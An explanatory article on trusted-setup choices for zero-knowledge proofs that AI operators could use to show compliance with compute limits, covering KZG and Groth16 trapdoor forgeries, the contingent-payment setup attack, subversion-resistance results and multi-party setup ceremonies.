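# Trusted setup choices for zero-knowledge proofs of compute compliance

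## What a compute compliance proof says and why it may need a setup

A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data that convinces whoever checks it that a statement is true, and discloses nothing else. Researchers in AI governance have proposed using such proofs to enforce limits on computing power. An AI company or a state would prove that its chips performed fewer operations than a law or treaty allows, without disclosing what it used them for. Several widely used proof systems first need a setup, a one-time step that generates public parameters from a secret number. Anyone who keeps that number, called the trapdoor, can make proofs of false statements that pass the check. The danger is greater here than in many other uses, because the party making the proof has a reason to cheat.

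The best-known compute threshold is in the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) has high-impact capabilities. Developers of such models have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 also tied reporting duties to a compute threshold, until it was revoked in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared these regimes with the UK's voluntary one and found that all three relied on developers' self-reported figures.

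In a compliance proof, the operator is the company or state that runs the chips and makes the proof. The verifier, which may be a regulator or the other side of a treaty, checks the proof. Third parties, such as a court or the remaining members of the treaty, see only the result and have to decide whether to rely on it.

The verifier worries that the reported total is false, while the operator worries about leaks, since usage figures for single chips would show when a training run started, how many chips it occupied and how often it stalled. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes worst-case assumptions about both parties. It treats each as a government colluding with all its domestic companies, and it assumes the verifier wants to steal model weights, code and training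 data. Third parties also worry that the operator and the verifier are colluding with each other.

Cankaya expects both sides to cheat only if they can stay hidden, so the verifier can deter them with a high enough chance of detection. A trapdoor undermines this deterrence because a proof forged with it looks like an honest one, so checking more proofs does not raise the chance of catching the forgery.

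### The running example

An operator runs 10,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Each chip counts its own operations and signs the count with a key stored in the chip. The operator commits to the 10,000 counts and proves that their sum is below 10²⁵.

Suppose each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40 percent of the peak 16-bit rate of an Nvidia H100. The fleet then performs 4×10¹⁸ operations per second and reaches the limit after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A proof covering a 90-day quarter therefore shows that the fleet averaged less than a third of that rate.

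This total covers the whole fleet, whereas the AI Act counts the operations behind one model. If the fleet stayed below 10²⁵ operations, no model trained only on those chips in that period can have exceeded that threshold. A fleet total above 10²⁵ doesn't show that any model exceeded it, since a company can reach that total by serving customers with small models. Counting per model requires a more complex system. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a separate processor that accompanies each accelerator and attaches a receipt to every intermediate result, so that an auditor can trace the receipts back to the start of training and add them up. The fleet total is the simpler case and raises the same questions about setup.

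The verifier sees the limit, the reporting period, the public keys of the 10,000 chips and the commitment to the counters. These values are the public inputs, and the proof is valid only for them. The counters and their sum stay private. The law or treaty has to fix the limit in advance, because a verifier that could demand proofs for any limit it chose could halve the range of possible totals with each answer.

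### The cryptographic terms

A commitment is a short value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. It must be hiding, so that the verifier learns nothing about the counters, and binding, so that the operator cannot later claim it stood for different counters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the two common constructions. One arranges hashes of the data in a tree and publishes the hash at the top, and the other uses elliptic curves.

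A circuit is the statement to be proved, written as a fixed set of equations between sums and products. The arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, which makes it harder to check that a total is below 10²⁵, because numbers that wrap around at p have no natural order. Circuits usually check the gap between the limit and the total instead. The operator writes the gap as 84 binary digits, which is enough for any number up to 10²⁵, and the circuit checks that each digit b satisfies b × b = b, which only 0 and 1 do. If the total were over the limit, the gap would be negative, and modulo p it would become a number too large for 84 digits. The circuit checks the counters in a similar way, since a counter of p − 5 would act as −5 and lower the total.

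The circuit must also link each counter to its chip. It can check the 10,000 signatures itself, but this requires many more equations. Alternatively, each chip can sign a commitment to its counter, and the verifier checks the signatures outside the proof.

The circuit's design affects how long it can be used without changes. Some researchers want the European threshold raised to 10²⁶. Because the limit is a public input, raising it would not change the circuit, provided the circuit has a few spare digits for the gap between the compute used and the limit. Adding a 10,001st chip would change the circuit, unless the designers had left empty slots that count as zero.

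Soundness means that a false statement cannot have a passing proof, so an operator whose counters add up to 1.3×10²⁵ cannot produce one. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) distinguishes proofs in the strict sense, which hold against a cheat with unlimited computing power, from arguments, which hold only against one with limited computing power. All the systems in practical use here are arguments. The paper also distinguishes proving that a statement is true from proving that one knows why it is true. This matters for the counters because, with some hiding commitments, a set of small counters that fits the commitment always exists mathematically, even if nobody could find it. The proof therefore has to show that the operator knows such a set.

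Zero knowledge protects the operator because the proof reveals only that the statement is true. For example, a verifier cannot tell a fleet that used 2×10²⁴ operations from one that used 9×10²⁴.

A curve point is a pair of numbers (x, y) that satisfies an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a large prime. A fixed rule adds two points to give a third, and kG means the sum of k copies of the point G. Computing kG from k and G is fast even when k has 75 digits. The number k is called the discrete logarithm of kG, and on a well-chosen curve nobody knows a feasible way to find a random k from G and kG on an ordinary computer.

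A counter is not random, though, and after 29 days it is at most about 10²¹. If the operator published cG for a counter c, known shortcuts would recover c in about 3×10¹⁰ steps, which is easy for a computer. The operator therefore adds a random multiple r of another point H and publishes cG + rH. The commitment for the whole fleet is the single point c₁G₁ + c₂G₂ + … + c₁₀₀₀₀G₁₀₀₀₀ + rH. It binds the operator only if the operator does not know how the points are related, such as a number k for which H = kG.

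A pairing is a map that takes two curve points, in practice from two different groups, and lets the verifier check a product of hidden numbers. Given points that encode x, y and z, the verifier can test whether x × y = z without learning any of the three. Since a circuit consists largely of products, such as b × b = b, pairings allow very short proofs.

The candidate proof systems fall into three families by the setup they require. Groth16 (Jens Groth, 2016) uses pairings and needs a new setup for every circuit. Systems built on KZG (Kate-Zaverucha-Goldberg) commitments also use pairings, but one universal setup serves every circuit up to a fixed size. STARKs, which rely on hash functions, and Bulletproofs, which use curve points without pairings, are transparent, meaning their parameters come from public randomness and have no trapdoor. The usual safeguard for the first two families is a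 ceremony in which several participants generate the parameters in turn, so that no single participant knows the trapdoor.

### Proposals and their status

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, set zero-knowledge proofs aside as impractical for large AI systems. The proofs required too much computation, by its estimate 500,000 times as much as the work itself, and existing proof systems revealed the model's architecture. The paper did not give setup as a reason.

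The estimate looks much too high. It starts from zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Baker and colleagues took this as the time for a single token (a word or part of one) and compared it with an ordinary speed of 668 tokens per second. Xia and colleagues and Cankaya both read the 803 seconds as the time for 2,048 tokens, which lowers the estimate to a factor of about 260. The real factor is probably higher, because a model can read a prompt faster than it writes an answer. For a step of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, Xia and colleagues report a factor of about a thousand. They also list a result from the company Attestable, which proved the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on one H100.

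RAND's two objections apply to the more ambitious aim of proving what the chips computed. They don't apply to the running example, because its circuit only adds up 10,000 numbers and doesn't involve a model, which is a far smaller task than any of those above, and because it reveals nothing about the operator's systems except the number of chips.

Cankaya has that aim and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B". Under plan A, devices on the network cables record hashes of the traffic. The verifier picks random samples, and computers that each side trusts separately re-run the work in a sealed room inside the operator's data centre. Proofs would replace the sealed room if they came to need little enough computation, and sampling makes that more feasible. By Cankaya's figures, if 100 chips produced proofs for a fleet of 200,000 and a day passed without a failure, the verifier could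 be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rules. Cankaya mentions setup in only one clause, to note that STARKs and one other family of proof systems need no trusted setup but have larger proofs.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) presents the most detailed design and argues that the overhead comes from existing methods, not from zero-knowledge proofs as such. In its protocol, the operator commits to the training procedure, the data and the initial weights before the run, and publishes hashes of intermediate results during it. An auditor then challenges randomly chosen steps, and the operator answers each challenge with a STARK-based proof. Each proof includes a running total of operations and fails if the total exceeds a bound published at the start. The design therefore enforces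 a compute limit using the training steps rather than signed counters.

The separate proofs combine into a single proof of about 200 kilobytes. The estimated overhead for training is 2 to 10 percent, and the target is a deployable proof of concept in roughly 36 months. Much of the design is still theoretical, and the paper lists thirteen open problems. The riskiest, according to the paper, is proving the backward pass of training in the chips' own floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has yet done for a model of even a million parameters. If that turned out to be impossible, the protocol would need to be redesigned.

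A STARK needs no setup ceremony, and the protocol has no ceremony stage. However, the security analysis allows for an outer Groth16 wrapper, which would require a trusted setup and bring back a trapdoor. In a more general definition in the same appendix, the prover publishes the common reference string (the public parameters). This is harmless if the parameters are transparent, but with a Groth16 wrapper it would give the trapdoor to the party under inspection.

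No government appears to have deployed any of this. Ansari found in April 2026 that none of the three jurisdictions had an independent technical way to check reported compute, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote two months later that enforcement still relied on self-reporting.

### Where the counters come from

Even with a flawless setup, a proof shows only that 10,000 signed numbers add up to less than 10²⁵, not that the numbers are true. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Ansari notes that they are accessible through firmware and that Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari says purpose-built metering still needs research and has no working prototypes, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years before enough chips carry it. Even purpose-built metering may not be enough against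 a hostile state. Cankaya recalls that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

Even accurate counters can give a misleading total. Chips missing from the list of public keys add nothing to the sum, which is why Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared data centres as separate from checking declarations. If the limit applies to a model rather than a fleet, the operator can also misreport what the chips are used for. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a developer who reports that 80 percent of a facility is serving customers when all of it is training one model. It also warns that a developer could import the results of an earlier run as outside data, so the operations that produced them are not counted.

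Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid chip counters by having the auditor's own device on the network count the exchanges between machines, which would expose undeclared training steps. This requires trusting that device instead, and their security analysis does not cover a device that colludes with the operator.

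## What the holder of a setup secret can do

A trapdoor lets its holder compute proofs that a verifier will accept for false statements, which an honest operator cannot do. The algebra is mostly division modulo a prime and is easiest to follow in KZG.

### Forging a KZG opening

A KZG commitment fixes a polynomial, and the operator can later prove the polynomial's value at a given point. Proof systems built on KZG encode a circuit's private values, such as the 10,000 counters, in polynomials. The verifier tests the circuit's equations by asking for the polynomials' values at a random point, so an operator who can prove false values can make false equations appear to hold.

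The setup draws a secret number τ and publishes P, τP, τ²P and so on, where P is a fixed curve point, along with Q and τQ in the second group. This list is the structured reference string (SRS). Anyone can combine its points into p(τ)P for a polynomial p without knowing τ, and p(τ)P is the commitment. To prove that p(z) = y, the operator uses the fact that p(X) − y is divisible by X − z only if p(z) = y. The operator divides, obtains a quotient q(X) and sends q(τ)P as the proof. The verifier then uses a pairing to check that

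p(τ) − y = q(τ) × (τ − z)

without learning p(τ), q(τ) or τ.

Real systems work modulo a prime of about 77 digits, but this example uses 101. Let p(X) = 3X + 5 and τ = 10, so the commitment hides p(10) = 35. The true value at 2 is 11, and the quotient (3X + 5 − 11)/(X − 2) is the constant 3. The check passes because 35 − 11 and 3 × (10 − 2) both equal 24.

Suppose the operator wants to claim that the value at 2 is 7. Dividing 3X + 5 − 7 by X − 2 leaves a remainder of 4, so there is no quotient polynomial, and an operator who has only the published points cannot compute a proof. An operator who knows τ needs only one number, (35 − 7)/(10 − 2) = 28/8. Modulo 101, dividing by 8 means multiplying by 38, because 8 × 38 = 304 = 3 × 101 + 1. The result is 28 × 38 = 1064, which is 54 modulo 101. The verifier computes 54 × 8 = 432, which is 28 modulo 101 and matches 35 − 7, so it accepts.

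The number 54 does not reveal the forgery. The polynomial 54X also takes the value 35 at 10 and 7 at 2, so an operator who had honestly committed to 54X would have sent the same commitment and proof. The forger doesn't need to know the committed polynomial. Anyone who knows τ can compute the proof by subtracting yP from the commitment and dividing the result by τ − z, so they can also open other people's commitments to false values.

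In *Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs* (2018), Fuchsbauer writes that soundness "completely breaks down" if anyone knows τ, and that there is no known way to create P, τP and τ²P without knowing τ. (SNARKs are short, single-message proofs.) The fleet commitment in the running example is a Pedersen commitment. It has no τ but fails in a similar way if the operator knows how its points are related.

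### Forging a Groth16 proof

Groth16 turns the whole circuit into one statement about polynomials. The public and private values serve as weights in three sums of fixed polynomials, U(X), V(X) and W(X). All the circuit's equations hold if U(X)V(X) − W(X) is a multiple of another fixed polynomial, t(X), and at least one fails if it isn't. A proof consists of three curve points, A, B and C, and the verifier checks that

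e(A, B) = e(α, β) · e(vk_x, γ) · e(C, δ)

where e is the pairing. The points α, β, γ and δ each encode a secret number of the same name. The point vk_x is a sum of points from the verification key, weighted by the public inputs, so in the running example it depends on the limit, the reporting period, the chips' keys and the commitment.

In the simplest forgery, the forger copies two points from the parameters, setting A = α and B = β. The left side then cancels the first term on the right, so the other two terms must cancel each other. They do if C = −(γ/δ)·vk_x, because the pairing multiplies hidden numbers and the δ in the last term cancels the δ in the denominator. The forger therefore needs only the ratio γ/δ and no counters.

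In terms of the hidden numbers, the check is AB = αβ + vγ + Cδ, where v is the number inside vk_x. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 101, with α = 4, β = 6, γ = 3, δ = 7 and v = 20. The forger sets A = α and B = β and computes C = −(3/7) × 20 = 78. The left side is then 4 × 6 = 24, and the right side is 24 + 60 + 546 = 630, which is also 24 modulo 101.

Many tools make forgery slightly easier. According to the online explainer *Groth16*, programs such as snarkjs fix γ at 1, so a forger needs to know only δ. If γ and δ are equal, their ratio is 1 and anyone can forge a proof without knowing a secret. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains this case, which let outsiders empty two applications with unfinished setups in 2026. One was a theft and the other a rescue by well-meaning hackers. The article's example is a forged proof that somebody knows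 two factors of 999. The forger supplies no factors, but the standard verification program accepts the proof.

Knowing τ is also enough to forge a proof, for the same reason as in KZG. If the private values break the circuit's equations, U(X)V(X) − W(X) is not a multiple of t(X), so there is no quotient polynomial. But an honest proof uses the quotient only through its value at τ, and an operator who knows τ can still compute the number (U(τ)V(τ) − W(τ))/t(τ). The operator can enter any private values, use this number in place of the quotient's value, and compute the rest of the proof as usual. A setup therefore has to hide both τ and the ratio γ/δ from everyone.

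### Why a forged proof looks honest

A verifier could easily reject every proof in which A = α. With the full trapdoor, the forger can avoid this by drawing two random numbers r and s, setting A = rP and B = sQ, and solving the check for C:

C = ((rs − αβ − vγ)/δ)·P

With the small numbers above, r = 9 and s = 11 give (99 − 24 − 60)/7 = 15/7 = 31.

An honest operator also draws fresh random numbers r and s for each proof. The number inside A is then α + U(τ) + rδ, and the number inside B is β + V(τ) + sδ. U(τ) and V(τ) depend on the counters, but r and s are random and δ is not zero, so rδ and sδ are equally likely to take any value modulo p. The same is true of the sums, so A and B are uniformly random in an honest proof, just as they are in a forged one. Only one C passes the check for a given A, B and set of public inputs.

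Honest and forged proofs therefore have identical distributions, so more computing power would not help a verifier tell them apart. To detect a forgery, the verifier would have to work out from the public inputs alone whether the statement was true, which the commitment is designed to prevent.

A forger who knows only γ/δ can do equally well by randomizing the forged proof. The explainer gives a procedure, useful for privacy, that turns any passing proof into a new passing proof using only public points. The forger picks random numbers k and m, divides A by k, replaces B with kB + kmδ, and adds mA to C. The new proof's A no longer equals α.

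Forging a proof also takes less work than honest proving, which is why developers simulate proofs to speed up their software tests. A very quick answer might make a verifier suspicious, so the forger can wait before sending the proof.

If a trapdoor leaked after years of quarterly reports, the verifier could not tell which old proofs were forged, and an honest operator could not use them to show it had complied. The operator could still open the chips' signed commitments to an inspector, but it would give up its secrecy by doing so. Opening them would expose a cheating operator, provided the chips had made the commitments with hashes or with points unrelated to the setup.

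A and B are uniformly random whatever the counters are. This hides a forgery, but it also means that the trapdoor holder learns nothing about the operator's counters from an honest proof, provided the parameters have the correct form.

### Why the trapdoor exists

The trapdoor is part of how cryptographers define zero knowledge. To show that proofs reveal nothing, they describe a simulator, which produces proofs with the right distribution without seeing the private data. If a simulator exists, the verifier could have produced something just like the proof without the operator's help, so the proof cannot have revealed anything.

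But if anyone could run the simulator, anyone could forge proofs. It therefore needs an advantage that a real operator lacks. In an interactive proof, where the verifier sends random challenges, the simulator can rewind the exchange and try again. A non-interactive proof is a single message, so there is nothing to rewind, and the simulator's advantage is knowing the secret behind the parameters. Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro (2016), in *NIZKs with an Untrusted CRS*, point out that this builds the possibility of subversion into the security requirement itself. (NIZK stands for non-interactive zero knowledge, and CRS for common reference string.)

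Transparent systems give the simulator a different advantage. Their security analysis treats a hash function as a truly random function whose outputs the simulator may choose. Nobody can choose the outputs of a real hash function, so these systems have no setup secret to protect.

### When the verifier makes the parameters

The operator must not know the trapdoor, so the obvious alternative is to let the verifier run the setup. One Bitcoin payment scheme used this approach.

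Zero-knowledge contingent payments, which Gregory Maxwell proposed in 2011, let people sell information for bitcoin without trusting each other. In the first implementation, the seller had solved a Sudoku puzzle for the buyer. The seller encrypted the solution and sent it with a hash of the key and a proof that the encrypted text contained a correct solution. The buyer then posted a payment that the seller could collect only by publishing the key. The proof system was Pinocchio, a predecessor of Groth16, and the buyer ran the setup. Letting the buyer run it seemed safe because the buyer was the only person the proof had to convince.

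Another developer asked whether the person who ran the setup could extract information from a proof. Maxwell (2016) answered in *The first successful Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payment* that secrecy "holds even if the initialization is malicious".

*Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited* (Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues, 2017) showed that this was false for the software in use. A Pinocchio proof consists of sums of parameter points, weighted by the values in the circuit. For each cell, the Sudoku circuit had a separate value for each possible digit, which was 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. A malicious buyer guessed a digit for one cell and set nearly all the points used to make the proof to zero, leaving only those for the guessed digit. One part of the proof was then the circuit's value for that digit times a point the buyer knew. If the result was zero, the guess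 was wrong; otherwise it was right, and the buyer had learned the cell's digit without paying.

Two simpler attacks had failed. The buyer could not substitute a different circuit, because the seller's software derived the circuit's polynomials itself. Choosing τ so that t(τ) = 0 made the proof leak a value, but the proof then failed the check that the software ran before sending it. In the attack that worked, the buyer arranged the zeros so that every equation still balanced, and the unmodified software sent the proof.

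The Sudoku program's author conceded in the Electric Coin Company's *Pay-to-sudoku Revisited* that the code had assumed the parameters were well formed and had not checked that certain points were nonzero. Maxwell's original idea was still sound. The attackers explained in Princeton CITP's *Breaking, fixing, and extending zero-knowledge contingent payments* (2017) that the flaw was trusting the buyer with the setup.

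A regulator could use the same method against a compliance circuit built on unchecked Pinocchio parameters, and could learn more than a yes or no. If it kept only the points for one chip's counter c, the proof would contain c times a known point. The regulator could then recover c using the shortcuts for small discrete logarithms.

### Which guarantees can survive a malicious setup

Bellare and colleagues worked out which guarantees a proof system can keep when an adversary generates its parameters. Subversion soundness means that the adversary still cannot make a passing proof of a false statement. Subversion zero knowledge means that honest proofs reveal nothing to the adversary beyond the truth of the statement. Its formal definition requires that, for every way of generating parameters, some simulator can imitate the parameters, the adversary's random choices and the proofs.

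They also considered a weaker form of secrecy called subversion witness indistinguishability. A witness is the private data that makes a statement true. Under this property, if several witnesses would make the statement true, the adversary cannot tell which one the operator used.

They prove that no system can combine subversion soundness with even ordinary zero knowledge, except for trivial statements, whose truth the verifier can decide alone. The proof treats the simulator as a cheating prover. If a system had both properties, the verifier could test any statement by running the simulator to get parameters, a trapdoor and a simulated proof, then checking whether the simulated proof passes.

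If the statement is true, the proof passes, because a failing proof would be easy to tell from an honest one. If the statement is false, the proof fails, because subversion soundness means that no cheat can succeed, even by generating the parameters in this way. The procedure therefore decides whether the statement is true without using any private data, so the verifier doesn't need a proof from the prover.

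This theorem rules out any version of Groth16 or KZG in which the operator could safely generate the parameters alone. It does not apply to transparent systems whose analysis relies on an idealised hash function, because their simulator's advantage does not come from the parameters.

The positive results show how much a system can keep:

| Guarantees under an honest setup | Guarantees under a malicious setup | Can a system have them all? |
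|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge | Soundness | Only for trivial statements |
| Soundness and zero knowledge | Zero knowledge | Yes, under a strong assumption about what the adversary must know |
| Soundness and witness indistinguishability | Soundness and witness indistinguishability | Yes, under a standard assumption about groups with pairings |
| Soundness and zero knowledge | Witness indistinguishability | Yes, if any system with soundness and zero knowledge exists |

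The protection that witness indistinguishability gives depends on the statement. A Sudoku puzzle normally has only one solution, so hiding which solution the prover used does not guarantee that the solution itself stays secret. Campanelli and colleagues noted this problem but still relied on witness indistinguishability in a new protocol for selling services. Fuchsbauer later showed in *WI Is Not Enough* (2019) that this protocol was insecure, and also broke their repaired version of the original scheme.

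In the running example, the value of this guarantee depends on the commitment. With the Pedersen commitment, every possible set of counters is consistent with the commitment for some choice of the random multiple of H. Witness indistinguishability then makes the proof look the same for every set of counters within the limit, which is most of what the operator wants. With a hash commitment, the operator can find only one consistent set of counters, so the guarantee gives little protection.

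### The checks that protect the operator

For Groth16, the operator can get full subversion zero knowledge by checking the parameters once, before the first proof. In the checks Fuchsbauer lists, the operator first confirms that none of the points encoding α, β, γ, δ and t(τ) is zero. If δ were zero, for instance, the random terms rδ and sδ would no longer mask the counters. The operator then uses pairings to confirm that each power of τ follows from the one before, and that the remaining points match these powers and the circuit.

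Fuchsbauer's proof assumes that nobody can produce P, τP and τ²P, with matching points in the second group, without knowing τ. Under this assumption, anyone who generated parameters that pass the checks must have known τ and, by a similar argument, δ. It does not follow that they knew α or β, and they could have picked a random curve point for α without knowing α itself. Fuchsbauer therefore constructed a simulator that needs only τ and δ.

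The assumption is strong, but witness indistinguishability holds without it. Once the parameters pass the checks, every valid witness gives the same distribution of proofs. An operator who uses Groth16 with a Pedersen commitment therefore doesn't need the assumption to hide which compliant counters it has.

Groth16 needs no changes to support these checks, and parameters already in use can stay in use if they pass. Pinocchio needs four extra points to make its parameters checkable. Campanelli and colleagues considered the computation for such checks somewhat heavy for contingent payments, but it hardly matters for an operator that checks once and reports every quarter with the same circuit. Fuchsbauer also argues, without a full proof, that payments in the cryptocurrency Zcash would stay anonymous even if everyone who took part in its setup had been malicious, provided users checked the parameters.

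The verifier cannot tell from an SRS whether the operator knows τ, because the SRS looks the same either way. One response is to let the verifier run the Groth16 setup alone. The verifier would then know that the operator had no trapdoor, and the operator could protect its secrets by checking the parameters.

However, this would not satisfy a court or the other members of a treaty. A regulator with the trapdoor can make a proof that passes for any public inputs, so outsiders could not tell whether a proof came from the operator. If the operator signed each proof, outsiders would know who had sent it, but not whether the regulator had shared the trapdoor with the operator.

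## Groth16: a new ceremony for every circuit

If a verifier runs the setup alone, only that verifier can trust the result. A ceremony divides the trapdoor among several participants, so a forger would need the secret numbers of all of them. Most Groth16 projects use the protocol from *Scalable Multi-party Computation for zk-SNARK Parameters in the Random Beacon Model* (Bowe, Gabizon and Miers, 2017). Phase 1 creates the powers of τ, which many circuits can share. Phase 2 adds the secret δ and produces the parameters for a single circuit.

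*Snarky Ceremonies* (Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues, 2021) explains that earlier protocols needed a fixed list of participants who all stayed active to the end, so one person going offline could stop the process. In the 2017 protocol, participants take turns and can leave for good after their turn. They don't have to keep a secret for later rounds, and the organisers don't have to settle the list in advance.

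### How a turn works

Phase 2 is the easier phase to follow because it has only one secret, δ, which starts at the public value 1. The first participant downloads the current parameters, which include the point δP, and draws a random number d. Multiplying δP by d gives a point that encodes dδ, so the participant can update δ without knowing it. The participant then adjusts the other parameters to match, publishes the new parameters and destroys d. Each later participant repeats these steps with the latest parameters.

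Suppose three participants draw 7, 23 and 58, and the arithmetic is modulo 101. Then δ is 7 after the first turn, 7 × 23 = 161 ≡ 60 after the second, and 60 × 58 = 3480 ≡ 46 after the third. The three would have to pool their numbers to learn that δ is 46.

If only the first and third participants collude, they know that 7 × 58 = 406, which is 2 modulo 101, so δ is twice the second participant's number. Doubling the numbers from 1 to 100 modulo 101 gives each of those numbers exactly once, so they learn nothing about δ from their own numbers. They can also see the points before and after the second turn, 7P and 60P, but to recover 23 from them they would have to solve a discrete logarithm, which is trivial modulo 101 but infeasible with 77-digit numbers.

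The same argument holds for any number of colluders, and the honest participant can take any turn. This one-honest-participant guarantee requires that the honest participant's number was unpredictable and that no copy of it survived on the computer. A faulty random number generator would do as much damage as a dishonest participant. Snarkjs, a widely used program for running ceremonies, asks each contributor to type some random text as an extra source of randomness.

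### The proof that accompanies each turn

Without further checks, the last participant could discard everyone else's work and publish normal-looking parameters built from a δ they chose themselves. To prevent this, each participant also publishes dP and a proof that they know d.

The explainer *Groth16* describes how this works. A hash function turns dP and the record of earlier turns into a point R in the second group. Nobody knows the discrete logarithm of R. The participant publishes dR, and anyone can then check two equations:

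e(dP, R) = e(P, dR)

e(δP, dR) = e(dδP, R)

The first equation confirms that dP and dR contain the same number, and the second confirms that the new δ is the old δ times that number. A cheat who wanted the final δ to be 5 would need d to equal 5 divided by the old δ. But anyone who knew that d could recover the old δ by dividing 5 by d, and so would have solved the discrete logarithm problem.

The checks also rule out d = 0, which would wipe out every contribution, and d = 1, which would add nothing.

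### Phase 1

In Phase 1, each participant draws separate factors for τ, α and β. A participant whose factor for τ is t multiplies τP by t, τ²P by t², τ³P by t³ and so on. If τ is 10, for example, the hidden powers modulo 101 are 10, 100 and 91. A participant with t = 3 multiplies them by 3, 9 and 27 and gets 30, 92 and 33, which are the first three powers of 30. Others can check the new list with the pairing test described earlier.

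Phase 1 works for any circuit small enough for its list of powers, so many projects start from a shared Phase 1. Kohlweiss and colleagues mention Perpetual Powers of Tau, an open-ended Phase 1 from which any project can branch off. The documentation for iden3's *snarkjs* links to a finished Phase 1 with 54 contributions, which supports circuits with up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) equations.

The running example needs far fewer equations. A counter needs 73 binary digits to cover a chip running at its peak rate for a whole quarter, so 10,000 counters require 730,000 digit checks. Linking the counters to the chips adds more equations, but the shared file would have room for over 300 times as many as the digit checks require.

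Reusing Phase 1 saves a lot of work. By the explainer's estimate, a Phase 1 turn for a circuit with about two million equations takes 21 minutes on a single processor thread. At the same speed, a turn for 268 million equations would take about 45 hours.

A state that trusted none of the 54 contributors could add its own contribution to the existing powers before Phase 2 began, rather than starting again. If it destroyed its factors, it would not matter whether the 54 had kept theirs.

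### How Phase 2 ties the parameters to one circuit

Phase 2 combines the powers of τ with the circuit's polynomials. Anyone can compute the starting parameters, which include one point for each private value in the circuit and points for the multiples of t(X). In each turn, the participant multiplies δ by d and divides all these points by d, so each point ends up divided by the final δ.

This division controls what an operator can put into C, the third point of a proof. The verifier's check pairs C with δ, which cancels the division. The operator can use the points for the private values in C because they are already divided by δ. An operator who doesn't know δ cannot divide the points for the public inputs in the same way. The forgery in the previous section requires that division, because with γ fixed at 1 it sets C to −vk_x divided by δ.

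If all the Phase 2 participants pool their numbers, they can compute δ and forge proofs for that circuit, however many honest people took part in Phase 1. Knowing τ is also enough to forge proofs, so honest participants in Phase 2 can't make up for collusion in Phase 1. Each phase therefore needs at least one honest participant. Collusion in Phase 2 affects only one circuit, but in Phase 1 it affects every circuit that builds on that phase.

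A Phase 2 with a single participant is no more secure than a setup run by one person. An operator could download a well-regarded Phase 1, make the only Phase 2 contribution itself, and still truthfully report that dozens of strangers took part in its setup.

### What the transcript shows

The transcript contains the proof from every turn, so anyone can check the whole chain from the first contribution to the final parameters. In snarkjs, one command takes the circuit, the Phase 1 file and the finished key, checks every Phase 2 contribution, and confirms that the key belongs to that circuit. A regulator needs this last check because an operator could otherwise supply a key from an honest ceremony for a different circuit, such as one that adds up the counters but never compares the total with the limit.

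The transcript cannot show whether the participants destroyed their numbers. It also cannot show how many people took part, since one person could take fifty turns under fifty names.

According to the explainer, participants must check that the final transcript includes their own contribution. A dishonest organiser could drop a contribution and continue from the parameters before it, and the remaining chain would still pass every check. A verifier that contributed to both phases, destroyed its secret numbers and found its contributions in the transcripts doesn't need to trust any other participant. A court that didn't take part has to trust that at least one participant in each phase was honest.

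### Random beacons and the security proofs

In the 2017 protocol, each phase ends with a turn that takes its factor from a random beacon, a source of public randomness whose value nobody can know before a set time. iden3 suggests taking a stock market's closing value, the results of several lotteries or a future blockchain block, and hashing it about a trillion times in a row. This is slow, so someone with some influence over the input would struggle to work out in time which input would suit them.

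The beacon removes the last participant's influence over the result. Without it, that person could try a million values of d, look at the parameters each one produced and publish the set they liked best. This would not reveal δ, but the parameters would no longer be random. Bowe, Gabizon and Miers relied on the beacon in their security proof. The beacon does not protect against collusion among all the participants, because its factor is public and they could multiply the δ they knew by it to get the trapdoor.

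Good beacons are hard to build. According to Kohlweiss and colleagues, one kind needs a complex setup ceremony of its own and another needs specialised hardware. In practice, projects have hashed a recent blockchain block, but the miners who produce blocks can bias the result.

Kohlweiss and colleagues proved that the ceremony is secure without a beacon. They required only that nobody who took part could forge a proof, not that the final parameters look as if a trusted party had drawn them at random. Under their definition, if the parameters pass the transcript checks and each phase had at least one honest participant, an attacker cannot convince an honest verifier without knowing a valid witness.

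The result also covers ceremonies that used a beacon, even a poor one, because the beacon counts as one more dishonest participant in the proof. The proof relies on two idealised assumptions: an attacker can make new curve points only by combining points it has already seen, and the hash function behaves like a random function.

The 2017 paper proved that a participant who passes the check must know d. Kohlweiss and colleagues found that the ceremony also needs the proof of knowing d to reveal nothing about d, and to remain reliable when a cheat has already seen other people's proofs. They changed the proof slightly and proved that it has both properties.

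iden3 still describes the beacon as a necessary last step in each phase. For two rival states it is probably better to leave it out, since they would otherwise have to agree on a source of randomness that neither could influence.

### How many people have taken part

Kohlweiss and colleagues list Zcash, Filecoin, Tornado Cash and Loopring among the projects that have run this ceremony. Zcash was the first prominent one, in 2018, for its Sapling upgrade. According to the explainer, that ceremony had about 200 participants, with no breakdown by phase given, and ceremonies in general have had anywhere from six to hundreds.

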